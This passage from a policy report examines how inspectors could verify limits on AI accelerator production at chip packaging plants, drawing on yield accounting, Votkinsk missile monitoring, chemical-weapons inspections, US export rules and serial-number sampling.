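The owner could try to make up the difference with fake rejects. Blank silicon is cheap, and packagers already use it legitimately in dummy dies. A package with dummy dies might look like any other reject from the outside, but X-rays or a cut through the package would probably expose it. If one reject in three were fake, a random sample of ten would miss all the fakes less than 2 percent of the time. If the same pile held only 10,000 fakes, inspectors would need to examine about 127 packages to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

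The plant could also label working accelerators as rejects and remove them from the scrap room later. X-rays would not reveal this, because the packages are real. Inspectors would have to repeat the final test on a sample of the rejects. They would also have to watch the plant destroy the rejects, or keep them under seal until it did.

Input records and scrap counts work best together, because subtracting the number of packages scrapped from the number started gives the number the plant finished. If inspectors knew the number started to within 0.5 percent and the number scrapped to within 1 percent, their estimate of the plant's output would be off by at most 11,400 accelerators. With the declared yield alone, the error in this example was 143,000.

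The calculation needs both the input records and the scrap count. The inputs alone give only an upper limit of 1.43 million finished accelerators. The same scrap count could come from a plant that started 1 million packages or 3 million.

### Products that use different numbers of parts

The balance works only if the inspector knows how many of each part an accelerator contains. Mistakes are most likely with memory. Suppose a plant declares 100,000 accelerators with six memory stacks each, but actually fits each one with five stacks and a dummy. It then has 100,000 stacks left over, enough for another 20,000 accelerators like these, and its memory deliveries would still match the declaration.

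Counting memory in gigabytes would create the same problem. Huawei lists the 950DT with either 96 or 144 gigabytes, both at the same bandwidth, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei is making the smaller version in 2026. A delivery of 14.4 million gigabytes would supply 100,000 of the larger version or 150,000 of the smaller one, before losses. The account should record each stack and its capacity.

When a package holds several processor dies, the interposer count also depends on whether they share one. Public teardowns have not established whether the two halves of a 910C do. If they do, and gaps add a tenth to the area, the formula gives about 14 interposers per wafer, enough for 14 accelerators. If each half has its own, a wafer carries about 37 smaller interposers, enough for 18 accelerators. Checking the plant's assembly drawing or opening one finished unit would settle the question.

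A line that makes several products needs a separate balance for each, since a shortage in one could otherwise cancel out a surplus in another. The plant would also have to record each time it moved parts that fit more than one product, such as standard memory stacks, between accounts. Accelerators without 2.5D packaging would not appear in these accounts unless the agreement also covered the ordinary lines that package them.

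### Repairs

A failed package is not always scrap. Some faults may be repairable, for example a bad joint between the interposer and the substrate. Suppose 80,000 of 100,000 packages pass final test the first time. The plant repairs 5,000 of the failures, which then pass. It now has 85,000 accelerators, and it can describe its yield in more than one way:

- 80 percent of packages passed at the first attempt.
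- 81 percent of all tests ended in a pass, because the repaired packages went through twice.
- 85 percent of the packages started became accelerators.

Only the last of these belongs in the formula. A plant could report the first accurately and still hide 5,000 accelerators. The plant might also sell a package with a faulty memory stack as a model with less memory. That package counts as an accelerator under an agreement, even if the plant's quality department recorded it as a failure.

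Repairs can also return parts to stock. If a worker removes a memory stack from a failed package and the plant reuses it, the records will show the same stack in two packages. Without an entry for recovered parts, the plant would seem to have made more accelerators than its deliveries allowed, and an inspector might take this as evidence of smuggled memory.

### Unfinished packages and stock

Dividing a month's good packages by the same month's starts gives a misleading yield when output is changing, because packaging takes about eight weeks (six to ten in Epoch AI's model). If a line starts 10 percent more packages every month, takes two months to finish them and has a true yield of 80 percent, its apparent yield will be 66 percent. An owner could use this number to justify declaring a yield of 70 percent. If starts instead fell by 15 percent a month, the same line's apparent yield would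 be 111 percent.

Epoch AI handles the delay by assigning two-thirds of the packaging work for each quarter's sales to the previous quarter. This is accurate enough to estimate the size of a market, but too rough for checking a declaration. The plant in the yield example starts about 27,500 packages a week and has around 220,000 unfinished at any time. If inspectors misjudge the packaging time by two weeks, their count of unfinished packages will be off by 55,000.

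Estimates of unfinished stock from company accounts are no better, because Nvidia and AMD do not publish how much of that stock has reached the packaging stage. Epoch AI assumes 70 percent for Nvidia in its dataset, but half for both companies in a separate analysis of supply constraints. Inspectors on site could instead count the trays and wafers on the opening and closing dates.

Inspectors would need to count parts by location, whoever owns them. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC kept the wafers in its die bank on its own books until it had completed them, so the customer's accounts would not have shown them as stock. But a Chinese contract packager would leave its customers' wafers off its balance sheet. An inspector who added up the financial accounts could therefore miss dies that were missing from both the customer's accounts and the packager's.

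The balance also needs to include finished accelerators. Nvidia had 700,000 H200s that had been packaged but not sold. A check based on sales would have missed them all, but the packaging plant's record of good packages would have included them.

### Which records have to be exact

Small errors matter much more in some records than in others. The table shows what each error could hide in the plant that starts 1.43 million packages a year, assuming eight memory stacks per package and 14 declared interposers per wafer.

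| Record | Error | Packages it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Interposers per wafer | 15 instead of 14 | 102,000 started |
| Unfinished stock | Two weeks of starts | 55,000 unfinished |
| Packages started | 1 percent | 14,300 started |
| Memory stacks received | 1 percent | 14,300 started |
| Rejects | 1 percent | 4,300 finished |

The number of interposers per wafer causes the largest error but is the easiest to check, since an inspector can count them on a single wafer. The count has to be exact, and the plant has to report every change of layout. Starts, passes and rejects should also be exact, because the plant's production system should already track them for its customers. For memory, the plant has to report the number of individual stacks and its opening and closing stock.

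Other records can be approximate. The figure for installed capacity only has to be accurate enough to rule out impossible claims. The average packaging time is useful for planning an inspection, but inspectors don't need it once they have counted the unfinished packages. The number of processor wafers received can serve as a rough check if the plant also keeps an exact count of the good dies that came from them.

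The best single record would be a serial number for each interposer position, which the plant assigns before it attaches the dies and keeps through final test. The plant would record each number as a good package, a reject or an unfinished unit. Inspectors could then pick a few hundred numbers at random and ask to see where each unit went. A repaired package would keep its number, so the plant could not count it twice. A package that took ten weeks to finish would not distort the yield.

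## Treaties and export rules that check goods at the assembly stage

No foreign inspectorate appears to have had access to a packaging plant's serial numbers or scrap counts. But states have let foreign inspectors examine missiles at the gate of an assembly plant and review chemical factories' production records. Since 2025, the US has also accepted statements from selected chip packagers as evidence under its export controls.

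### Missiles leaving Votkinsk

In the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Enforcing the ban on new production meant monitoring a factory at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals. According to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the factory had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars, but the SS-25 had an extra stage and its second stage was 20 centimetres longer.

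Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants. The first Americans arrived at Votkinsk on 2 July 1988, and Soviet inspectors went to a former rocket motor plant in Utah. Inspectors watched the exits day and night and patrolled the fence, but could not enter the factory. At Votkinsk they could weigh and measure any railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, and use an imaging machine to find the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year they could also choose a missile at random and look into its open canister.

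An oversized X-ray scanner called CargoScan was supposed to examine every missile that left the factory. Without it, the inspectors' eight canister openings would have been a weak check. If the factory had shipped 80 missiles in a year and one was an SS-20, the inspectors would have had a 10 percent chance of opening the right canister. If ten were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would have been 67 percent.

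CargoScan also caused the most serious dispute. Soviet officials raised concerns about X-ray safety, the storage of its magnetic tapes and the joint operating procedures. On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the factory, and the American commander asked to scan it. The Soviets had not yet agreed that the machine was ready, so the railcar waited under American observation for eight days. On 9 March the Soviets opened the missile's canister for the inspectors, then took the railcar away unscanned. Two more railcars left that day after only a manual inspection. According to FAS, the US Secretary of State protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and by the end of the month the inspectors were scanning railcars.

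The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. The inspectors knew at once that the Soviets were denying them a scan but had no power to stop the train. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) concludes from this and other treaties that settling such disputes often depends more on politics than on technique.

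The INF Treaty allowed monitoring for 13 years, until 2001. By then START I also allowed the Americans to be at Votkinsk, and they stayed until it expired in December 2009. START I is closer to an accelerator agreement than the INF Treaty is, because it set limits instead of imposing a complete ban. Each side could have at most 250 non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers. Every missile for those launchers carried a unique identifier, a production number that inspectors could compare with the owner's declarations. New START, signed in 2010, ended the permanent presence at Votkinsk. It instead required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the factory, and it extended the identifiers to more types of missile.

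At the gate, inspectors relied mainly on their own measurements and needed little Soviet paperwork. They had a good chance of catching banned missiles in permitted canisters, but they could not detect missiles that had left before inspections began. In 1990 it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23s, a banned type that Votkinsk had once assembled. The Soviet Union had not listed them in its treaty data. An accelerator agreement would have the same problem with chips finished before inspections began.

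Inspectors at one factory also can't see production elsewhere. The US left the INF Treaty in 2019 over a Russian cruise missile from a different manufacturer. Russia denied that the missile broke the treaty, and INF inspections had ended long before 2019.

### Chemical plants that make many products

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers thousands of civilian plants, most of which have never made anything for a weapon. Many of these plants can switch between products, as a packaging line can. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the convention's inspections.

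The convention defines production capacity as the "annual quantitative potential for manufacturing a specific chemical". Under the full definition, published by the OPCW, this equals the nameplate capacity, which is the plant's output when run for maximum quantity, as shown by one or more test runs. If that figure is not available, the owner uses the design capacity, a theoretical calculation of the same quantity based on the process the plant uses, or plans to use if it has not started.

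This would be a good starting point for a packaging declaration because it measures capacity for a specific product. A line that can process 1,000 interposer wafers a month could start 28,000 packages with two-field interposers or 17,000 with three-field ones. Both figures are correct, but adding them would count the same machines twice. Test runs would be harder to adopt for packaging because a package takes about two months to pass through the line. Inspectors would probably have to time each step separately and calculate the line's capacity from the slowest one.

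The definition assumes that a line keeps its current process, so a smartphone packaging line would have no accelerator capacity until its owner converted it. A declaration would still need the separate entry for convertible machines suggested earlier.

OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets duties according to how dangerous a chemical is and how widely industry uses it. Schedule 1 lists chemical weapons and chemicals with few other uses. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some civilian uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities. For most other organic chemicals, the duties apply to plants above a certain size.

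| Chemicals | Annual amount that requires a declaration | Annual amount that allows routine inspection | Notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times as much | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

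Companies report to their government, which sends the declaration to the OPCW. For a Schedule 2 plant, the government declares the plant's location, its capacity for each listed chemical, and whether it is dedicated to that work or makes several products. The government also declares how much of each chemical the site made, processed and consumed in the past year, and the amounts expected for the next. Schedule 3 declarations are much less precise, giving production only in bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. A limit on accelerators could not work with a band that wide.

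On a Schedule 2 visit, inspectors check that production matches the declaration, that no one has diverted the chemical to weapons, and that the plant is not making any Schedule 1 chemicals. They can follow the process from the delivery of raw materials through the pipes and reaction vessels to storage. They can also inspect waste treatment areas and the equipment for disposing of chemicals that fail specifications, which is the equivalent of a packager's scrap room. They can examine records and take samples.

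The owner can protect trade secrets unrelated to these questions. For example, OPCW inspectors can set their chemical analysis to show only matches with the chemicals they are looking for, which keeps the plant's other products confidential. A packager with several competing customers would want similar protection.

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are infrequent. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals combined, the yearly limit for each state is three inspections plus 5 percent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. If a state declares 1,000 such sites, inspectors can visit only 2 percent of them in a year. There are far fewer advanced packaging plants, so inspectors could visit each one more often.

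For the most dangerous chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention limits equipment as well as output. A state's main facility for making small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals may have no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels over 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. An inspector can check these limits without knowing what the plant has produced. A limit on the number of bonding machines would work similarly, but those machines also make permitted products, so the limit would restrict ordinary business too.

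The system is best at catching declared plants whose equipment, samples or records do not match their declarations. It is weaker against sites that a state conceals, and routine visits do not cover chemicals outside the declared categories. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, although OPCW investigators found that the Syrian air force had used it as a weapon. Any member that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection almost anywhere on another member's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

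### The US rule on chip packagers

The United States wrote its rule in response to chip designers who misrepresented their products. A foundry could make a die that seemed too weak to need an export licence, and the customer could then pay another company to join several such dies in one package. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes this risk and gives packagers a role in checking for it.

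The rule applies to logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface. When a foundry or packager wants to export such a chip or transfer it within a country, it must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre processor. It then has to follow the licence requirements for these processors unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

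- A designer whom BIS has approved or authorised states the chip's performance, and the figures are below the control limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packager on BIS's approved list makes the same attestation.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The published text gives no higher figure for 2028. One paragraph also seems to apply the presumption to packages below the threshold, although the explanation in the same document applies it to those above. Mistakes like these would be much harder to correct in a treaty.

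The packager can estimate the number of transistors in a package by multiplying each advanced logic die's area by the maximum transistor density of its manufacturing process, then adding up the results. This may greatly overestimate the true number, so if the estimate is under the limit, the true number is too. In borderline cases, the packager can use the design file to get a closer estimate.

If a process can fit 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, a 300-square-millimetre die would count as 27 billion transistors and pass, but two of these dies in one package would count as 54 billion and fail. The foundry might know only the first figure, while the packager would know the second.

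The method could also help define an accelerator in an agreement. At the same density, the two compute dies of a Huawei Ascend 950PR would have about 72 billion transistors, so the chip would exceed the threshold even without HBM or an interposer. Like the large-die definition suggested earlier, the threshold would also cover some server processors.

BIS initially approved 24 packagers, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel, ASE and Amkor. To apply, a company must have packaged, tested or assembled chips, or have credible plans to do so. It must also describe its ownership and any ties to governments or armed forces, promise to keep records of its application, and agree to let US officials visit. Once approved, it must promptly report important changes to the information it gave.

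SJ Semiconductor, JCET and Tongfu cannot qualify, because the rule excludes any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS explains that such companies could come under strong pressure to give false information. A Chinese declaration of packaging output would depend on records from these companies.

Approved packagers do not have to report how many packages they finish, although BIS can impose reporting requirements on them if it has concerns. Foundries, by contrast, must give BIS quarterly reports with the product names and quantities of controlled chips they sold to authorised designers, a category for companies that are based in Taiwan or certain other places and have not yet gained full approval. Foundries do not have to include sales to approved designers such as Nvidia and AMD, so their figures would not add up to a total number of accelerators.

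BIS has changed the rule twice in 2026. In April, its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave authorised designers until 31 December to apply for approval, more than eight months longer than before. After that date, a designer can keep authorised status for only 180 days after it applies.

The second change directly affects packagers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, gives designers in countries that need a licence for advanced AI chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption. The restriction depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). 이 (2026) explained in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that foundries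 and approved packagers can no longer vouch for chips from designers in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Those designers now need approval or authorisation themselves.

According to 이, the change is meant to stop Chinese-owned front companies in South-East Asia from splitting designs into chips below the transistor limit. An honest packager might not catch this, because it could correctly attest that each package has 25 billion transistors and the buyer could then connect thousands of them in a data centre. The change suggests that US officials no longer consider a truthful description of the package sufficient when they distrust the customer, but it is not evidence that packagers lied.

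The packager's attestation works best against a designer who misstates what will be in the finished package. It offers less protection if the packager itself lies, and almost none when Chinese companies make and package the accelerators in China.

### From missiles to packages

An accelerator is much easier to carry past an inspector than a missile. Epoch AI's estimate of about 750,000 Huawei accelerators with HBM in 2026 is roughly 2,050 a day. If ten packages fit on a tray, these would fill about 205 trays, which could stand on a single pallet. Inspectors at a packaging plant would therefore have to consider even a worker's bag, whereas those at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile.

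Accelerators may also be a tiny share of a plant's output. Silicon Integrity's planned Nanjing plant would produce more than 800 other packages for each accelerator, even if every 2.5D wafer carried 20 accelerators.

Random checks could still catch large shipments under false labels. Suppose the ordinary packages leave in 30,000 crates a year, and the owner hides 150,000 accelerators by putting 500 in each of 300 crates. Inspectors who X-rayed 300 crates at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one crate with hidden accelerators. If the owner used three crates, the chance would drop to 3 percent, but only 1,500 accelerators would be hidden. Missing that many would probably be acceptable under an agreement that limited production to hundreds of thousands.

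However, opening crates would not reveal that a plant had made too many accelerators, because the extra ones would look the same as those it declared. A single SS-20 was enough to prove a violation of the INF Treaty, but inspectors checking a numerical limit need a reliable total, so START I's identifiers are a more useful precedent than CargoScan. To find accelerators that never received an identifier, inspectors would also have to compare the list of identifiers with deliveries of parts, as in the material balance described earlier.

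For that they would need access to the inside of the plant, and the chemical inspections are a better model than the missile ones. But a visit of a few days would be too short to follow packages that take two months to finish. Inspectors would have to return, or leave seals and cameras between visits, to know that the records described the same packages throughout. (The next section covers proposals for doing this at AI chip plants.)

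A permanent team at every plant would be expensive. A nurse on the American team at Votkinsk recalled that up to 30 people lived there on about a hectare of land and watched the exits in 12-hour shifts. Teams of that size at twenty packaging plants would require 600 people. They would still miss a captive line at an undeclared site, whereas the Americans knew where the Soviet Union assembled its SS-20s.

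Delays would also be more disruptive. The Soviets held back one missile for eight days while the two sides argued about CargoScan. If inspectors stopped all shipments of Huawei's HBM accelerators for eight days, they would hold up about 16,000 that the packagers' customers were waiting for. An agreement would need to specify which checks could replace a broken or disputed machine, as opening the canister did for the first of the three railcars.

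## How inspectors could use packaging plants under an AI agreement

Researchers have published several plans for verifying an AI agreement by tracking hardware. The earlier plans place production checks at wafer fabs. Two recent plans also mention packaging, but neither describes what inspectors would do at a packaging plant. Many of the methods proposed for fabs and data centres would also work at packaging plants.

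### Where the proposals place their checks

Baker describes a hypothetical agreement under which states report every cutting-edge AI chip to an international organisation, with its location and a unique identifier. At fabs, instruments on the machines would record production, and inspectors would watch the exits and look for undeclared purchases of materials. At data centres, inspectors would pick identifiers at random and ask to see the chips. Baker's list of sites also includes suppliers, storage facilities and plants that destroy old chips, but not packaging plants. This leaves a gap, because fabs ship wafers of dies, and some dies will fail or wait months for assembly. Baker offers the system as an illustration, not a recommendation, but tentatively considers it highly reliable because anyone hiding many chips would have to get past at least five layers of checks.

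Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, also propose inspecting fabs. They suggest that inspectors could estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. Neither measure would work well for packaging. Silicon Integrity plans to use only one of the three floors in its new plant, and a packager needs lithography for just a few layers. The number of bonding machines would be a better measure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Wasil and colleagues think physical inspections need some more research but no technical breakthrough.

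*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is more optimistic. It counts fewer than 20 fabs worldwide that make cutting-edge AI chips, and rates inspecting and continuously monitoring them as highly feasible in under a year. It also proposes a register of important production sites and a requirement that companies document each transfer of chips and components. The register and the transfer records could both cover packaging plants, although the inspections the paper describes are at fabs.

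The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would track AI chips from the production of memory and processor dies, through testing, packaging and assembly, to their arrival at declared data centres. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues call monitoring existing production "quite feasible" because so few companies make the most advanced chips, but they acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. They leave the monitoring methods to a future annex.

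In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) also propose tracking chips through packaging. Of the eight proposals they compare, six call for tracking chip production and three for inspecting fabs, but the comparison has no separate category for packaging. They expect tracking to work because only a handful of advanced packaging plants exist worldwide and TSMC has no rival of similar scale. This argument is weak for China, where about 20 contract packagers are moving into advanced packaging. They also argue that a secret fab would be too large and complex to build today. That applies less to a packaging line, which can share a floor with ordinary production.

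### Inside a declared plant

Inspectors would start with an inventory. The plant would declare its floor plan and machines, and inspectors would walk through the building to check the declaration and look for rooms missing from the plan. They would put tamper-evident tags on the bonding machines and final testers, because every accelerator should pass through both. They would also count the parts in stock, the finished packages and the roughly two months' worth of unfinished ones. Any mistake in this opening count would carry over into later accounts.

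Inspectors would next read the placement counters on the bonding machines. If each accelerator has two processor dies and four memory stacks, 60,000 placements would imply about 10,000 packages, and the plant's log should contain about 10,000 new entries, one for each interposer position. The plant would have to explain a large difference, for example by showing that it had placed dummy dies.

Inspectors could not watch all of this in person. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes physical inspection as usable now but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. Cameras and seals could cover the time between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald,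 2026) recommends placing each camera in view of another, so that any tampering would be recorded. It also suggests cameras with a built-in cryptographic certificate, so that inspectors can confirm which camera the pictures came from.

At a packaging plant, cameras could cover the exits, the finished-goods store and the scrap room, while keeping the machine settings out of view. Accelerators would be hard to count on camera, because a day's output can fit on one pallet. Instead, the plant could pack them in sealed crates with a list of serial numbers, and inspectors could open a random selection. Inspectors would also need to open some crates of other products.

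Final test is the natural place to create the permanent record. The plant would enter each package's test result and, if the package passed, link its interposer number to the accelerator's serial number. The entry would also give the model, the date, and how many processor dies and memory stacks the package contains. A serial number written into permanent memory on the processor would be harder to change than one printed on a label. The plant would send each day's entries to the inspectorate before learning whether inspectors were coming.

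An owner might skip the final test to keep an accelerator out of this record, but the accelerator's interposer number would already be in the log, with no test result beside it. Inspectors could list all packages that entered the line more than three months earlier and still had no result, then ask to see them.

Plants would put failed packages in a locked scrap room. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would treat broken AI chips as working ones until the owner destroyed them under supervision, which is a sensible rule for packaging rejects. It would also ban salvaging parts without permission. Packagers should probably get this permission routinely, as long as they record each memory stack they recover. Inspectors would retest a sample of the remaining rejects before watching the plant destroy them.

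The same draft requires 14 days' notice of every transfer. Huawei is estimated to make an average of about 2,050 accelerators with HBM a day in 2026, so holding each one for two weeks after completion would leave about 29,000 waiting at any time. Packagers could avoid most of this delay by filing a shipping schedule while the packages were still on the production line and adding the serial numbers on the day of dispatch.

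### Matching serial numbers

Inspectors could then compare the packaging log with the accelerators in data centres. They could pick an installed accelerator at random and look for its number in the log. If the number was missing, someone might have packaged the accelerator in secret. Inspectors could also pick a number from the log and ask the owner to produce that accelerator. If the owner could not, the accelerator might have gone to an undeclared site.

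This second check requires good sales records. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows groups of chips with up to the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s, or about 32 Ascend 950s, to stay outside declared facilities. An accelerator missing from every declared data centre could therefore still be in a small, lawful cluster.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a way to check without visiting. The inspectorate would name a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby office. The deadline would leave little time to bring it back from another country. The extra work should be modest, since data centres already replace failed chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia processors in which about 0.45 percent a year needed replacing.

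Random checks can be efficient because the number needed depends on the share of missing entries, not on the total number of accelerators. If a share *s* of installed accelerators is missing from the log, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With 1 percent missing, 299 checks give a 95 percent chance. The table applies the formula to a million installed accelerators.

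| Share missing from the log | Accelerators missing | Checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 30,000 |

The same method requires many more checks when illicit chips are a tiny share of the total. Baker calculates that inspectors would need about 580,000 checks a year to have a 90 percent chance of finding a group of 10,000 illicit chips among 2.5 billion.

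A clean result from 300 checks would let inspectors say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of accelerators were missing from the log. Out of a million accelerators, almost 10,000 could still be missing.

Inspectors also have to spread their checks across the whole stock. Suppose a million accelerators are divided evenly among 20 data centres, and one data centre holds all 10,000 that are missing from the log. If inspectors made 150 checks at each of two randomly chosen data centres, they would have only a 10 percent chance of visiting the right one. If they made 15 checks at each of the 20, they would have about a 96 percent chance of finding an unlogged accelerator. At 15 minutes a check, this would take less than four hours per site.

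A single missing number would be grounds for an investigation but not for an accusation. If clerical errors affected 0.1 percent of entries, 300 checks would have a 26 percent chance of finding at least one unmatched accelerator even if nobody cheated. Repairs would also put data-centre registers out of date. At the replacement rate in the Nvidia study, owners of a million accelerators would replace about 1,100 between the 90-day updates in the draft treaty.

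### Copied numbers and fake accelerators

Serial numbers are easy to copy, and Scher and Thiergart warn that basic ones are "not adversarially robust". A 2026 US indictment shows how someone might exploit this. Prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to replace equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly impersonated an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

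Inspectors could detect a replica chip by switching it on and testing it. Avellar and Grunewald recommend reading serial numbers as a first screen, then powering up the chip and verifying its identity using a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart think secure chip identities are highly feasible within one to three years. Many AI chips already have some form of secure identity, but it is uncertain whether the keys would be safe from a government with physical access to the chip.

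A working accelerator with a copied number is harder to detect. Suppose a million accelerators include 10,000 unlogged ones, each with the number of a different logged accelerator. Every number would be in the log, so inspectors would have to find two accelerators with the same number. If they checked 300 accelerators at random, the chance of finding such a pair would be less than 0.1 percent. They would need to check about 17,000 for a 95 percent chance.

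A register of locations would largely solve this problem. If owners declared the data centre and rack position of every accelerator, a copied number would either appear twice in the register or turn up on an accelerator in the wrong place. About 300 checks would again be enough. The packaging log should therefore feed into a register of locations.

### Accelerators that inspectors never see

Random checks can't detect accelerators that inspectors have no chance of selecting. Suppose China has a million logged accelerators in declared data centres, and an undeclared packaging line has made another 100,000. If those 100,000 are in undeclared data centres, every accelerator inspectors check will match the log, even if they check all million declared ones.

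If the owner instead put the extra 100,000 accelerators in declared data centres, they would make up 9 percent of the total there, and 32 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. To keep using secretly packaged accelerators, a state would therefore have to hide the data centres as well as the packaging line, which is the main benefit of serial matching against undeclared production.

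Hiding the data centres might not be very difficult. In computing power, 100,000 Ascend 950s equal about 50,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100 equivalents because of its distinctive cooling equipment, unless the owner tries to conceal it. A data centre with 1,000 H100 equivalents has cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels. A state could divide the accelerators among 50 sites of that size, though more people would then know about them.

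*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that checking what chips are doing works only to the extent that monitoring covers the total stock of chips. Nuclear inspectors have usually needed outside help to find undeclared sites. Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear sites, and found that in three of them (Syria, North Korea and Iran) the agency learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. An AI inspectorate would probably need similar tips to find a hidden packaging line, as well as the right to visit the suspected address.

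### Packaging compared with other checkpoints

Data centres are by far the most numerous sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that use more than 0.1 megawatts. Most of these have no AI chips. The table compares data centres with the three production stages.

| Checkpoint | Sites | What a count would cover | What owners would have to reveal | Timing |
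|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabs | Fewer than 20 worldwide for cutting-edge AI chips | Newly made processor dies, including ones that never become accelerators | Manufacturing processes and die yields | Up to about eight months before an Ascend is finished |
| Memory plants | A few companies, with CXMT the main one in China | Memory for accelerators with HBM | Memory output and yields | About five months before |
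| Packaging plants | About 20 contract packagers in China, plus captive lines | Whole accelerators assembled at declared plants | Packaging yields, customers and product designs | From two months before until final test |
| Data centres | Hundreds of large ones and thousands of small ones | Installed accelerators of any age or origin | Locations and computing capacity | After installation |

Fabs offer the earliest warning, and a secret one would be the hardest to build. But counting dies at Chinese fabs would have missed those Huawei stockpiled from TSMC. Monitoring memory plants would be useful while HBM is scarce, but would miss smuggled HBM and the half of Huawei's 2026 accelerators that probably do not use it.

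Packaging is the best place to count new accelerators made in China, because packaging records include every finished unit, wherever its parts came from. This works only if the treaty's definition is broad enough to include processors like the Ascend 950PR, which probably has no HBM. Scher and colleagues say that inspectors could recognise AI chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. For the 950PR, inspectors would probably have to rely on the circuits.

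Of these checkpoints, only data centres let inspectors count accelerators that already exist. Inspectors could check serial numbers there without reading any software or data, which would be less intrusive than checking what the chips are computing. But a data-centre count would miss accelerators in warehouses, which the packaging log would include. A limit on Chinese production therefore needs both the count and the log, with inspectors using memory deliveries to check whether the log is complete.

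### Objections and replies

Hidden in-house packaging lines are the most serious problem. The draft by Scher and colleagues would partly address this by making it illegal to produce AI chips at any unmonitored plant. A single recently made accelerator that no declared plant had packaged would then be evidence of a violation, even if inspectors could not estimate how many others existed. Inspectors could also ask memory and substrate suppliers where any unaccounted-for deliveries went.

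Workers might report a secret line too. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. They recognise that a determined government could stop employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular interviews in person. Even in a private interview, few people in China would probably report a state project to foreigners. If a government controlled the line, its suppliers and the data centres, packaging inspections might miss the line entirely.

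Another difficulty is that the packaging log would not cover accelerators made before the agreement. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei will have made about 2.3 million in 2025 and 2026. If an agreement began in January 2027 and Huawei continued at its 2026 rate, the log would cover only about 40 percent of the accelerators Huawei had made since the start of 2025 after one year, and two-thirds after three. Most of the accelerators that inspectors could not match to the log early on would therefore have an innocent explanation.

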